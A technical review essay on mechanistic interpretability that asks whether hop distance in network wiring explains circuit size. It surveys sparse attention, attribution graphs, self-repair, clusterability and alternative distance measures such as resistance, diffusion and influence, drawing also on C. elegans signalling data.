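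The wiring in these models is sparse, but training determines it. The study measures circuits by their number of edges rather than by path length or expansion. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and a lower loss. But widening the model, like making its weights sparser, changes path lengths and the number of connections per unit at the same time. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability.

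### Removing attention links after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from dense models and fine-tuned them to use fewer attention links. Each head gets a gate for every pair of positions, which is open with probability

P(A_ij = 1) = σ(q_i · k_j),

where σ is the logistic function. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at a chosen target.

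For GPT-2, the target was 3.50, against 3.48 for the original model, and only 0.22% of the links stayed active. For OLMo-7B, the target was 2.29, against 2.25 for the original, and 0.44% stayed active. GPT-2's input texts were 64 tokens long, so a causal mask allows 2,080 token pairs. If the percentage refers to those pairs, GPT-2 kept about five links per head on average.

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads and links by how much the output changed when each took its value from an altered prompt. They kept only as many of the highest-ranked ones as were needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. Copying a letter sequence took 61 of GPT-2's 144 heads before sparsification and 9 after. Across all the tasks, including indirect object identification and greater-than, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer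 links.

The prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" shows why distance does not explain this. The features for "large" at position 5 promote the answer "small" at position 8. In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of this effect, all reading at position 5 and writing directly to position 8. The dense model takes more than forty heads to reach the same share. Yet the shortest path is one hop in both models, because position 8 can attend directly to position 5.

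This is good evidence that dense attention is more spread out than the tasks require. It is weaker evidence about the original models, because fine-tuning may have replaced their mechanisms with simpler ones. The 90% threshold also leaves a tenth of the preference unexplained.

### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Each attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing* describes a single prompt and uses learned features as units. *Circuit Tracing* studies an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both ordinary transformers rather than sparse or expander-like ones. Before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically keeps about 10% of the nodes and one edge in 500, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

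The paper also measures the average length of paths from an input token to the output, weighted by influence. A path's influence is the product of the absolute strengths of its edges, after the strengths of the edges entering each node are scaled to add up to one. The average length is 2.3 for a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, and 3.7 for one made with a per-layer transcoder, whose features each write to one layer. Both figures appear next to example graphs for the same prompt, so they may not be typical of other prompts.

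The per-layer and cross-layer graphs describe the same computation in the same model, so the difference in path length comes from the features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path in which every feature represents Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph replaces the whole path with features in layer 1.

*Circuit Tracing* presents shorter paths as an advantage because a reader has fewer links to interpret, whereas in the argument against locality they are a problem. The paper also warns that shortening paths can be misleading. For example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not.

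The transcoder does not reproduce the model's activations exactly, so the graphs include error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens; the rest starts at error nodes. For another example prompt, this score is 0.61 for the cross-layer graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph. Completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained, is 0.80 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78 for the per-layer graph.

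Completeness rises slowly as a graph grows. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the figures are:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes account for more than half of the total, while the next 209 add only 0.29. So a few units explain much of this behaviour, but many small contributions make up the rest.

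Even a complete graph would omit part of the mechanism, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

One result in the paper does depend on distance. When the researchers changed a feature, the replacement model underlying the graph predicted the direction of the effect well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but much less well many layers later. The paper attributes this decline to errors that build up in the replacement model, so the result does not show that the effects themselves fade. Layer distance also differs from hop distance, since a cross-layer feature can affect any later layer directly.

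### What happens when a component is removed

Removing one component of a language model can change how the others work, so the effects of the removal are not always contained. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off one attention layer at a time and measured each layer's contribution to the output on prompts that test factual recall. Another layer often compensated for the missing one. This self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, which could have taught them to cope with missing parts.

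Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the correct token's score, and removing it causes a later layer to add 1.5 points more than usual. The final score falls by only 0.5, so a test that measures only the output underestimates the layer's direct contribution by a factor of four. A search that removes edges with small effects may then discard the layer.

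McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely token. This may explain some of the repair, since these layers have less to suppress when the signal is weaker.

In the same experiments, removing an attention layer typically affected only a few later layers. Hop distance cannot explain which layers respond, because every later layer is one hop from the removed one. The experiments removed whole layers, so they do not show how far the effects of a single neuron or feature spread.

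*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continue this work. The second title suggests that the correction happens soon after the change. If so, researchers would have to measure a component's own effect before the next layers correct for it.

### Clusters in trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether trained image classifiers divide into groups of neurons with strong connections inside and weak ones between. They treated the absolute size of each weight as the strength of an edge and divided each network into 12 clusters with a spectral algorithm. Their measure, the n-cut, is

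Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total edge strength leaving cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its neurons' edge strengths. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's edge strength that leaves it.

The comparison networks had the weights within each layer shuffled at random. The simpler networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruning removed 90% of their weights. Shuffling turns such a network into a random sparse network of the same density, which is close to an expander. A neuron keeps about 26 of its 256 possible inputs from the previous hidden layer, and after shuffling, about 92% of neuron pairs two layers apart are connected by a path.

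| Network | Share leaving a cluster, trained | Share leaving a cluster, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Simple network, pruned, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Simple network, pruned, with L1 penalty | 84% | 23% |
| Small convolutional network, pruned, with dropout | 86% | 84% |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned, with dropout | 53% | 66% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 65% | 68% |
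| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 34% | 35% |

The first four rows are for networks trained on handwritten digits. Many of the trained networks, including all six ImageNet models, were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. But the differences are often small, and in most rows more than half of a cluster's edge strength goes to neurons outside it. With an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, the trained network was far less clusterable than its shuffles. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), also had mixed results. Only one in ten of its CIFAR-10 networks was more clusterable than all 320 shuffles, and half were less clusterable than all of them.

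In a second control, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights of some pruned networks. This kept every connection in place, so no hop distance changed. The trained networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled ones, so part of their modularity comes from where the strong weights are, which hop distance ignores.

With two clusters instead of twelve, the trained networks no longer differed from the fully shuffled ones in this way. On the digits, the n-cut was 0.333 for trained networks and 0.330 for shuffled ones. Depth probably explains this. If weights have the same average size in every layer, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers gives an n-cut of about 0.34, and shuffling within layers does not change that cut.

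Clusters seem to develop with learning. On random images that the network could not learn, the n-cut was 9.34, about the same as for the shuffles (9.33). On a smaller random set that it could memorise, the n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles.

To test whether clusters do distinct jobs, Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, compared them with random groups of the same size in the same layer. The tests measured how much performance depends on a group and how consistently its neurons respond to the same features. Some but not all clusters did better than random groups. In one image classifier, clusters based on the neurons' activations were coherent unusually often, so activations may be a better guide to modules than connections are.

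### An input graph beside the learned attention

In graph transformers, researchers can compare learned attention with distances in the data. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained models with one or two layers and one or two heads to classify nodes in seven networks of papers or web pages. Two of the four designs let nodes attend only to their neighbours, with either fixed or learned weights. The other two were dense, allowing attention between all nodes, and one of these favoured close nodes. None of the four used expander links.

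The third design builds hop distance into attention by adding 1/(hop distance) to each score. The effect is weak because, when the scores are otherwise equal, a neighbour gets at most e (about 2.7) times as much attention as any distant node. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a node's four neighbours would then together get about 1% of its attention.

El and colleagues traced information through a model by averaging the attention matrices of the heads in each layer and multiplying the results across layers. When attention could link any two nodes, the resulting pattern tended not to correlate with the input graph. Some nodes strongly affected predictions throughout the graph, regardless of distance. On graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes, model designs with similar accuracy moved information differently.

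Distance was still useful on some data. Restricting attention to neighbours gave the best accuracy on the two citation networks, where linked papers usually share a topic. Unrestricted attention did best on three university networks, where linked pages often belong to different categories. The mild preference for close nodes did best on the two Wikipedia networks. Whether nearby nodes matter most therefore depends on the task, and a model can perform well without following the input graph.

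The method gives only a rough estimate of influence because, unlike attention rollout, it leaves out the residual stream. One- and two-layer models also have little room for long chains of attention.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares circuit size in lattice-like and expander-like networks of equal loss. Filan and colleagues came closest by changing the simple networks' initial weights. They randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten labels, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different labels by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same label by 4.6. After training and pruning, 48% of a cluster's edge strength connected it to other clusters, compared with 74% in ordinary networks, and accuracy on the digits stayed at about 98%. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks. The study did not measure circuits, so it does not show whether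 the more modular networks were easier to explain.

A direct test could compare three networks with the same depth, number of weights and loss, built from layers of 1,024 units with 32 inputs per unit. In the lattice, the positions in each layer form a ring, and each unit takes input from the 32 nearest positions in the previous layer. In the expander, each unit takes input from 32 random positions. The small-world network is the lattice with a few per cent of its links moved to random positions, which gives short paths without removing the small cuts. None of the networks could have a residual stream that every unit takes input from, because this would make the hop distance between all units short.

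The lattice needs 32 layers to connect opposite sides of the ring, so a shallower one could not solve tasks that combine distant inputs. The experiment would therefore need networks with at least 32 layers, or tasks whose related inputs are close together. Repeating it with the inputs in random order would show how much the lattice benefits from having related inputs near each other.

Researchers would then search for circuits with the same method and the same target loss on each task, as Gao and colleagues did. They could also remove single units and record how many others change at each hop distance. If short paths make circuits larger, circuits in both the small-world network and the expander should need more edges than those in the lattice. If the lack of small cuts is responsible, only circuits in the expander should need more. If the number of inputs per unit matters most, circuits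 should be about the same size in all three networks.

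## Alternatives to counting hops

Hop distance gives every connection the same length. Other distances give connections different lengths, count every route instead of only the shortest, measure effects directly, or place the units in a space that the researcher chooses. These distances need different information, and they can rank the same units differently.

A network of six units is enough to compare several of them. Three inputs, a, b and c, feed two hidden units and an output:

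p = ReLU(b + c), q = ReLU(c), y = 0.1a + 0.9p − 0.9q.

Input a is one hop from y, while b and c are two hops away.

### Weighted shortest paths

Suppose each edge e has a length ℓ(e). The weighted distance is the smallest total length of any path,

d(u, v) = min over paths of Σ ℓ(e).

The researcher needs the wiring and a rule for turning weights into lengths. If each connection has length ℓ = 1/|w|, strong connections are short. In the example, a is 10 units from y, and b is 1 + 1/0.9, or about 2.11, units from y.

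The rule for converting weights to lengths matters because different weights can compute the same function. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, but changes the lengths of those connections if they are based on 1/|w|. With ℓ = −log|w|, the two changes cancel on any path through the neuron, but weights with magnitude above 1 have negative lengths.

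Weighting the edges of a random graph changes the best route through it but does not create distant regions. In *First passage percolation on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, Bhamidi, van der Hofstad and Hooghiemstra (2010) gave each edge an independent random length from an exponential distribution. With an average of λ edges per node, the shortest weighted path has about (λ/(λ − 1)) log n hops. For a million nodes and λ = 8, this is about 16 hops, compared with about 7 for the path with the fewest edges, and both numbers grow with log n.

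Balls also still grow exponentially. On a random 8-regular graph with these lengths, each newly reached node uses up one edge and adds seven, so the number of edges leaving a ball of radius r grows like e^(6r). Extending the radius by one average edge length multiplies the number of nodes in the ball by about 400, until unreached nodes become scarce.

Edge weights matter more when nearly every pair of nodes is one hop apart. In the complete graph, Bhamidi and colleagues' result gives a shortest weighted path of about log n hops, or 14 for a million nodes. According to *Shortest-weight paths in random regular graphs* (2012), the typical weighted distance in the complete graph is (log n)/n, and the largest between any two nodes is three times that. These results assume that edge lengths are independent and that edges run both ways, and neither is true of a trained network.

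### Resistance and commute distance

Effective resistance, which appeared earlier in the analysis of over-squashing, takes every route into account. Let L = D − W, where W contains the edge weights and D has each node's total weight on its diagonal. The resistance is

R_uv = (e_u − e_v)ᵀ L⁺ (e_u − e_v),

where e_u is 1 at node u and 0 elsewhere, and L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L. The commute distance C_uv is the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from u to v and back. It equals R_uv times the sum of all degrees, so the two distances rank pairs identically.

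People often use commute distance to find clusters, because additional routes between two nodes bring them closer. Von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, showed that this fails on many large graphs. There, the resistance approaches

R_uv ≈ 1/d_u + 1/d_v,

where d_u and d_v are the two nodes' degrees. Current leaves u through d_u parallel edges, which together have a resistance of 1/d_u, and enters v through d_v edges. Between the two neighbourhoods there are so many routes that they add almost nothing. In terms of the random walk, by the time it reaches v it has wandered so long that its starting point no longer matters.

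Every node then has the same nearest neighbour, the node with the highest degree. The approximation holds even for a random graph with two planted clusters, as long as each node's number of links to the other cluster also grows with n. In simulations, about 1,000 nodes were often enough to make the approximation very close.

The spectral gap controls the error. For an unweighted d-regular graph, von Luxburg and colleagues prove that the relative error is at most

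(1/d) · (1/(1 − λ₂/d) + 2).

For the expander with d = 100 and λ = 20, every resistance is therefore within 3.3% of 0.02 ohms. The limit requires degrees that grow with n, so it does not strictly cover expanders of fixed degree. For the 8-regular Ramanujan graph, the error bound is 62%, which is too loose to be useful. But the tree estimate used earlier gives a resistance of about 0.292 × (1 − 7^(−r)) ohms at r hops, or 0.286 at two hops and 0.291 at three, so resistance changes very little beyond two hops.

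Resistance also ignores the direction and sign of connections. In the example, if each edge conducts in proportion to |w|, c is the input closest to y because two routes join them. But when b = c = 1, those routes cancel, so a small change to c has no effect on y.

### Diffusion distance

Diffusion distance compares where random walks from two nodes end up after t steps. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) gives it as

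D_t²(x, z) = Σⱼ λⱼ^(2t) (ψⱼ(x) − ψⱼ(z))²,

where λⱼ and ψⱼ are now the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the walk's transition matrix. The researcher needs the wiring and a choice of t.

The method works best on a graph with a few clusters. *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Eigenfunctions of Fokker-Planck operators* explains that when a few eigenvalues are close to one and the rest are much smaller, the first few eigenvectors give nearly the whole distance. In an expander, only the first eigenvalue is close to one. Its eigenvector has the same value at every node and contributes nothing to the distance, so no small set of coordinates can approximate it. The lecture notes include the question of what happens on an expander of constant degree.

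On the 8-regular Ramanujan graph, short walks barely distinguish distant pairs. Three-step walks (t = 3) from two nodes seven or more hops apart cannot meet. If there are no short cycles near either node, all such pairs have the same diffusion distance, and they make up at least 84% of all pairs. Longer walks do not help, because the diffusion distance D_t is at most √2 × 0.66ᵗ, so all the nodes converge to one point as t grows.

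Very short walks can even place adjacent nodes farther apart than nodes that only share a neighbour. At t = 1, two adjacent nodes with no common neighbour have a distance of 0.5, the same as a distant pair, while two nodes with one common neighbour have a distance of 0.47. *Fractional diffusion on the human proteome* describes a continuous version that avoids this by replacing the steps with the matrix e^(−tL).

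### Distance from measured influence

The distances so far come from the network's connections. A researcher can instead run the model and measure how much one unit affects another. *A Path Already Walked*, a workshop proposal from 2026, defines the influence of u on v as

I(u → v) = average over inputs of ‖∂v/∂u‖²_F,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives. Activation patching replaces the derivative with a change of finite size. For a single input to the example network, we can use the simpler distance 1/|∂y/∂u|. The table sets b = c = 1.

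| Input | Hops to y | Weighted path | Resistance | Influence on y | Influence distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| b | 2 | 2.11 | 1.82 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| c | 2 | 2.11 | 1.06 | 0 | infinite |

Input a is the closest to y by hops, but by influence b is the closest and c is the furthest, even though b and c are the same number of hops from y.

The order also depends on the input. If b is −2 instead of 1, p is zero and a small change to b has no effect, so b is infinitely far from y. The second route from c no longer cancels the first, so c's distance falls to 1.11. The size of the change also matters. Raising b from −2 to 1 increases y by 1.8, even though the derivative at −2 is zero.

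On an expander, influence distance can have almost any pattern that the wiring allows. The toy network with 126 relevant connections had short paths everywhere, but on its task most of its units were infinitely far from the output by this measure. Influence distance is usually not symmetric, since an input can affect an output but not the reverse. It can also violate the triangle inequality. With b = c = 1, the distances from c to p and from p to y are 1 and 1.11, but the distance from c to y is infinite.

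### Wiring and signals in a worm

Biologists have mapped the synapses of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in detail, so researchers can test whether its wiring predicts how strongly one neuron influences another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated one neuron at a time with light and recorded calcium activity in the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

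Neurons separated by more hops in the wiring diagram were less likely to have a functional connection, meaning that stimulating one reliably changed the activity of the other. Only 6% of pairs met the test for a functional connection, and these were 2.1 hops apart on average. But the test was strict, and many pairs could not be classified as either functionally connected or unconnected.

A short distance did not guarantee an effect, since a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse met the standard for having no functional connection. A simulation based on the wiring, including indirect routes, also predicted response sizes poorly. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to their own measurements, its predictions improved but remained poor.

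Part of the reason is that neurons can also signal without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that diffuse to other cells. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron two or three hops away. In mutants that lack a protein needed for this release, those responses were weaker or absent. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* uses gene expression to map the possible peptide links and finds a dense network with a large core of highly interconnected neurons.

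In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared the structure of the two networks. According to *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, an abstract for a talk on this work, neurons of the pharynx form a distinct community in both networks, but many other features differ dramatically. The wiring is still informative. Andrew Leifer, who worked on both studies, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

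If an artificial network's graph includes every operation, the network has no counterpart to the worm's peptides, so a missing path proves that there is no influence. A missing path in the worm's synaptic wiring does not prove this. Like the worm, though, artificial networks can have direct connections without a measurable effect, as the string example showed.

### Features that are active together

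Another option is to ignore connections and compare activity. If ρ is the correlation between two features' activations over a set of texts, then

d = √(2(1 − ρ))

is the typical difference between them after scaling both to a mean of zero and a variance of one. *A Path Already Walked* calls graphs built from such correlations functional connectivity, as neuroscientists do, and distinguishes them from structural connectivity (weights) and effective connectivity (influence). Co-activation distance requires only recorded activations.

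The behaviour of a correlation-based distance on an expander depends on the coupling. In the ferromagnet on a random 3-regular graph with t = 0.4, neighbours are 1.10 apart, and units five hops apart are at distance 1.41, the value for uncorrelated units. With t = 0.6, neighbours are 0.52 apart and nearly all distant pairs are 0.63 apart, so the whole graph looks like one neighbourhood.

Correlation also does not establish influence. In the example network, if b is always zero and c varies, p and q always have the same value, so their co-activation distance is zero even though neither can affect the other. Randi and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that rely on correlations alone, and add that such methods can find relations only among neurons that happen to be active.

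### Giving neurons positions

Neurons in an ordinary layer have no meaningful positions, because reordering them along with their weights leaves the function unchanged. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, supply them through brain-inspired modular training, the method mentioned earlier that encourages short connections. It spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line and minimises

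prediction loss + λ(Σ d_ijk |w_ijk| + bias cost),

where w_ijk is the weight from neuron j in one layer to neuron k in the next, d_ijk is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the layers have no width, all connections are equally long and the penalty reduces to an ordinary L1 penalty.

Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, so the program also swaps neurons within a layer whenever this lowers the length penalty. When trained on one task whose two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two separate modules. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies the same method to recurrent networks.

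With the penalty, accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the loss on one of three formula-fitting tasks rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the later part of the network, though the modules mostly stayed in the same places.

Visible modules may still depend on one another. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting.

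If an expander's wiring is fixed, moving the neurons cannot make most of its connections short. By the earlier bound on spatial arrangements, the root-mean-square edge length in an 8-regular Ramanujan graph is at least 58% of the root-mean-square distance between random pairs of nodes. In the expander with d = 100, it is at least 89%. The penalty can still weaken long connections, but then the network no longer relies on the connections that made it an expander.

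### Using the geometry of the task

Some tasks supply their own distances. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) study the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), two small models that solve puzzles by applying transformer modules repeatedly. Each model keeps a high-level and a low-level state for every cell of the puzzle. Before taking any measurements, Miyanishi and Morimura define a neighbourhood N(v) for each cell v. In a maze, N(v) contains the cells within one step of v along the path. In Sudoku, it is the 3 × 3 box containing v, and in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, it is the connected object of one colour that contains v.

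They then add noise to the state at v and measure the change A[u, v] at every cell u. The locality score is the share of the change that stays in the neighbourhood:

L(v) = Σ_(u in N(v)) A[u, v] / Σ_u A[u, v].

A baseline gives the score expected from neighbourhoods of the same size without locality, which is 0.026 in mazes. TRM's high-level state scored 0.580 within one cycle of computation, but only 0.039 when the effect passed from one cycle to a later one. Single updates were therefore quite local, but repeated updates spread their effects over the maze.

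Derivatives and patching sometimes disagreed. In TRM's low-level state on mazes, an average of 58% of the influence on a cell, as measured by the Jacobian, came from the same cell. With patching, only 3% of the effect stayed in the neighbourhood, close to the baseline. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the Jacobian score divides up the influences on a target, while the patching score divides up the effects of a source. In a larger model for 3D scenes, attention and derivatives were local inside the encoder, but patching there gave scores near the baseline.

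This approach defines nearness independently of the network's wiring and of measured influence, but the researcher still has to choose a geometry. Cells in a Sudoku row constrain one another as much as cells in a box do, yet this approach treats most cells in the same row as distant. Many language tasks have no obvious geometry like that of a maze.

### Declaring the graph first

*A Path Already Walked* argues that researchers should borrow measures from network neuroscience only after declaring what they are measuring. They should state:

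- which components are nodes and how effects become edges, including what happens to signs and directions;
- which prompts define the graph;
- what threshold or density they use, and how they treat pairs without a path;
- which null model they compare with, and what behaviour the graph is supposed to predict.

The null model should keep the architecture, density, degrees and layer order of the original network. Otherwise, a claim about network structure may mainly reflect choices made in preparing the data.

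One proposed test asks whether graphs of influence are small worlds. In the simplest case, it uses

σ = (C/C_rand)/(L/L_rand),

where C is the clustering, L is the mean path length, and the other two values are averages over the null model. The proposal predicts that σ will be higher than in the null model, and that summaries of hubs will improve predictions on new data where measures of single units do poorly. The claim fails if σ is no higher than in the null model and the summaries add nothing beyond those measures.

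The formula does not suit every network. In a complete graph, C and L are both 1, as they are in any null model with the same density, so σ is always 1. A plain stack of layers has no triangles, and neither does a null model that keeps the layers, so C/C_rand is zero divided by zero. According to the proposal, dense attention can make some of these statistics trivial. The proposal includes no transformer experiments to support its predictions.

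### Which distances presuppose the result

An explanation that relies on nearness needs a definition of "near" that does not already depend on which units matter.

| Distance | What it needs | Independent of measured influence? | On an expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted path | wiring, weights, a length rule | Yes | balls still grow exponentially |
| Resistance or commute | wiring, without signs or directions | Yes | nearly the same for all distant pairs |
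| Diffusion | wiring, number of steps | Yes | nearly the same for distant pairs, then shrinks to zero |
| Influence | trained model, inputs, type of change | No | depends on what the network learned |
| Co-activation | recorded activations | Yes, but a common cause can bring units together | depends on the coupling |
| Assigned positions | positions and a cost during training | Yes | most fixed connections stay long |
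| Task geometry | a task with known neighbourhoods | Yes | unaffected by the wiring |

Distances based on wiring are not circular, but on an expander they have much the same weakness as hop distance. Depth is also defined in advance, but it cannot distinguish units in the same layer. Measuring co-activation requires data from the running model, but it does not require assuming the causal effects that a circuit is supposed to explain.

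Using influence distance to show that nearby units matter most is circular, because units count as "nearby" when they have large effects. Researchers can still use it to make testable claims, such as that only 50 units lie within a given distance of the output, or that the units closest on one set of prompts will also have the largest effects on another.
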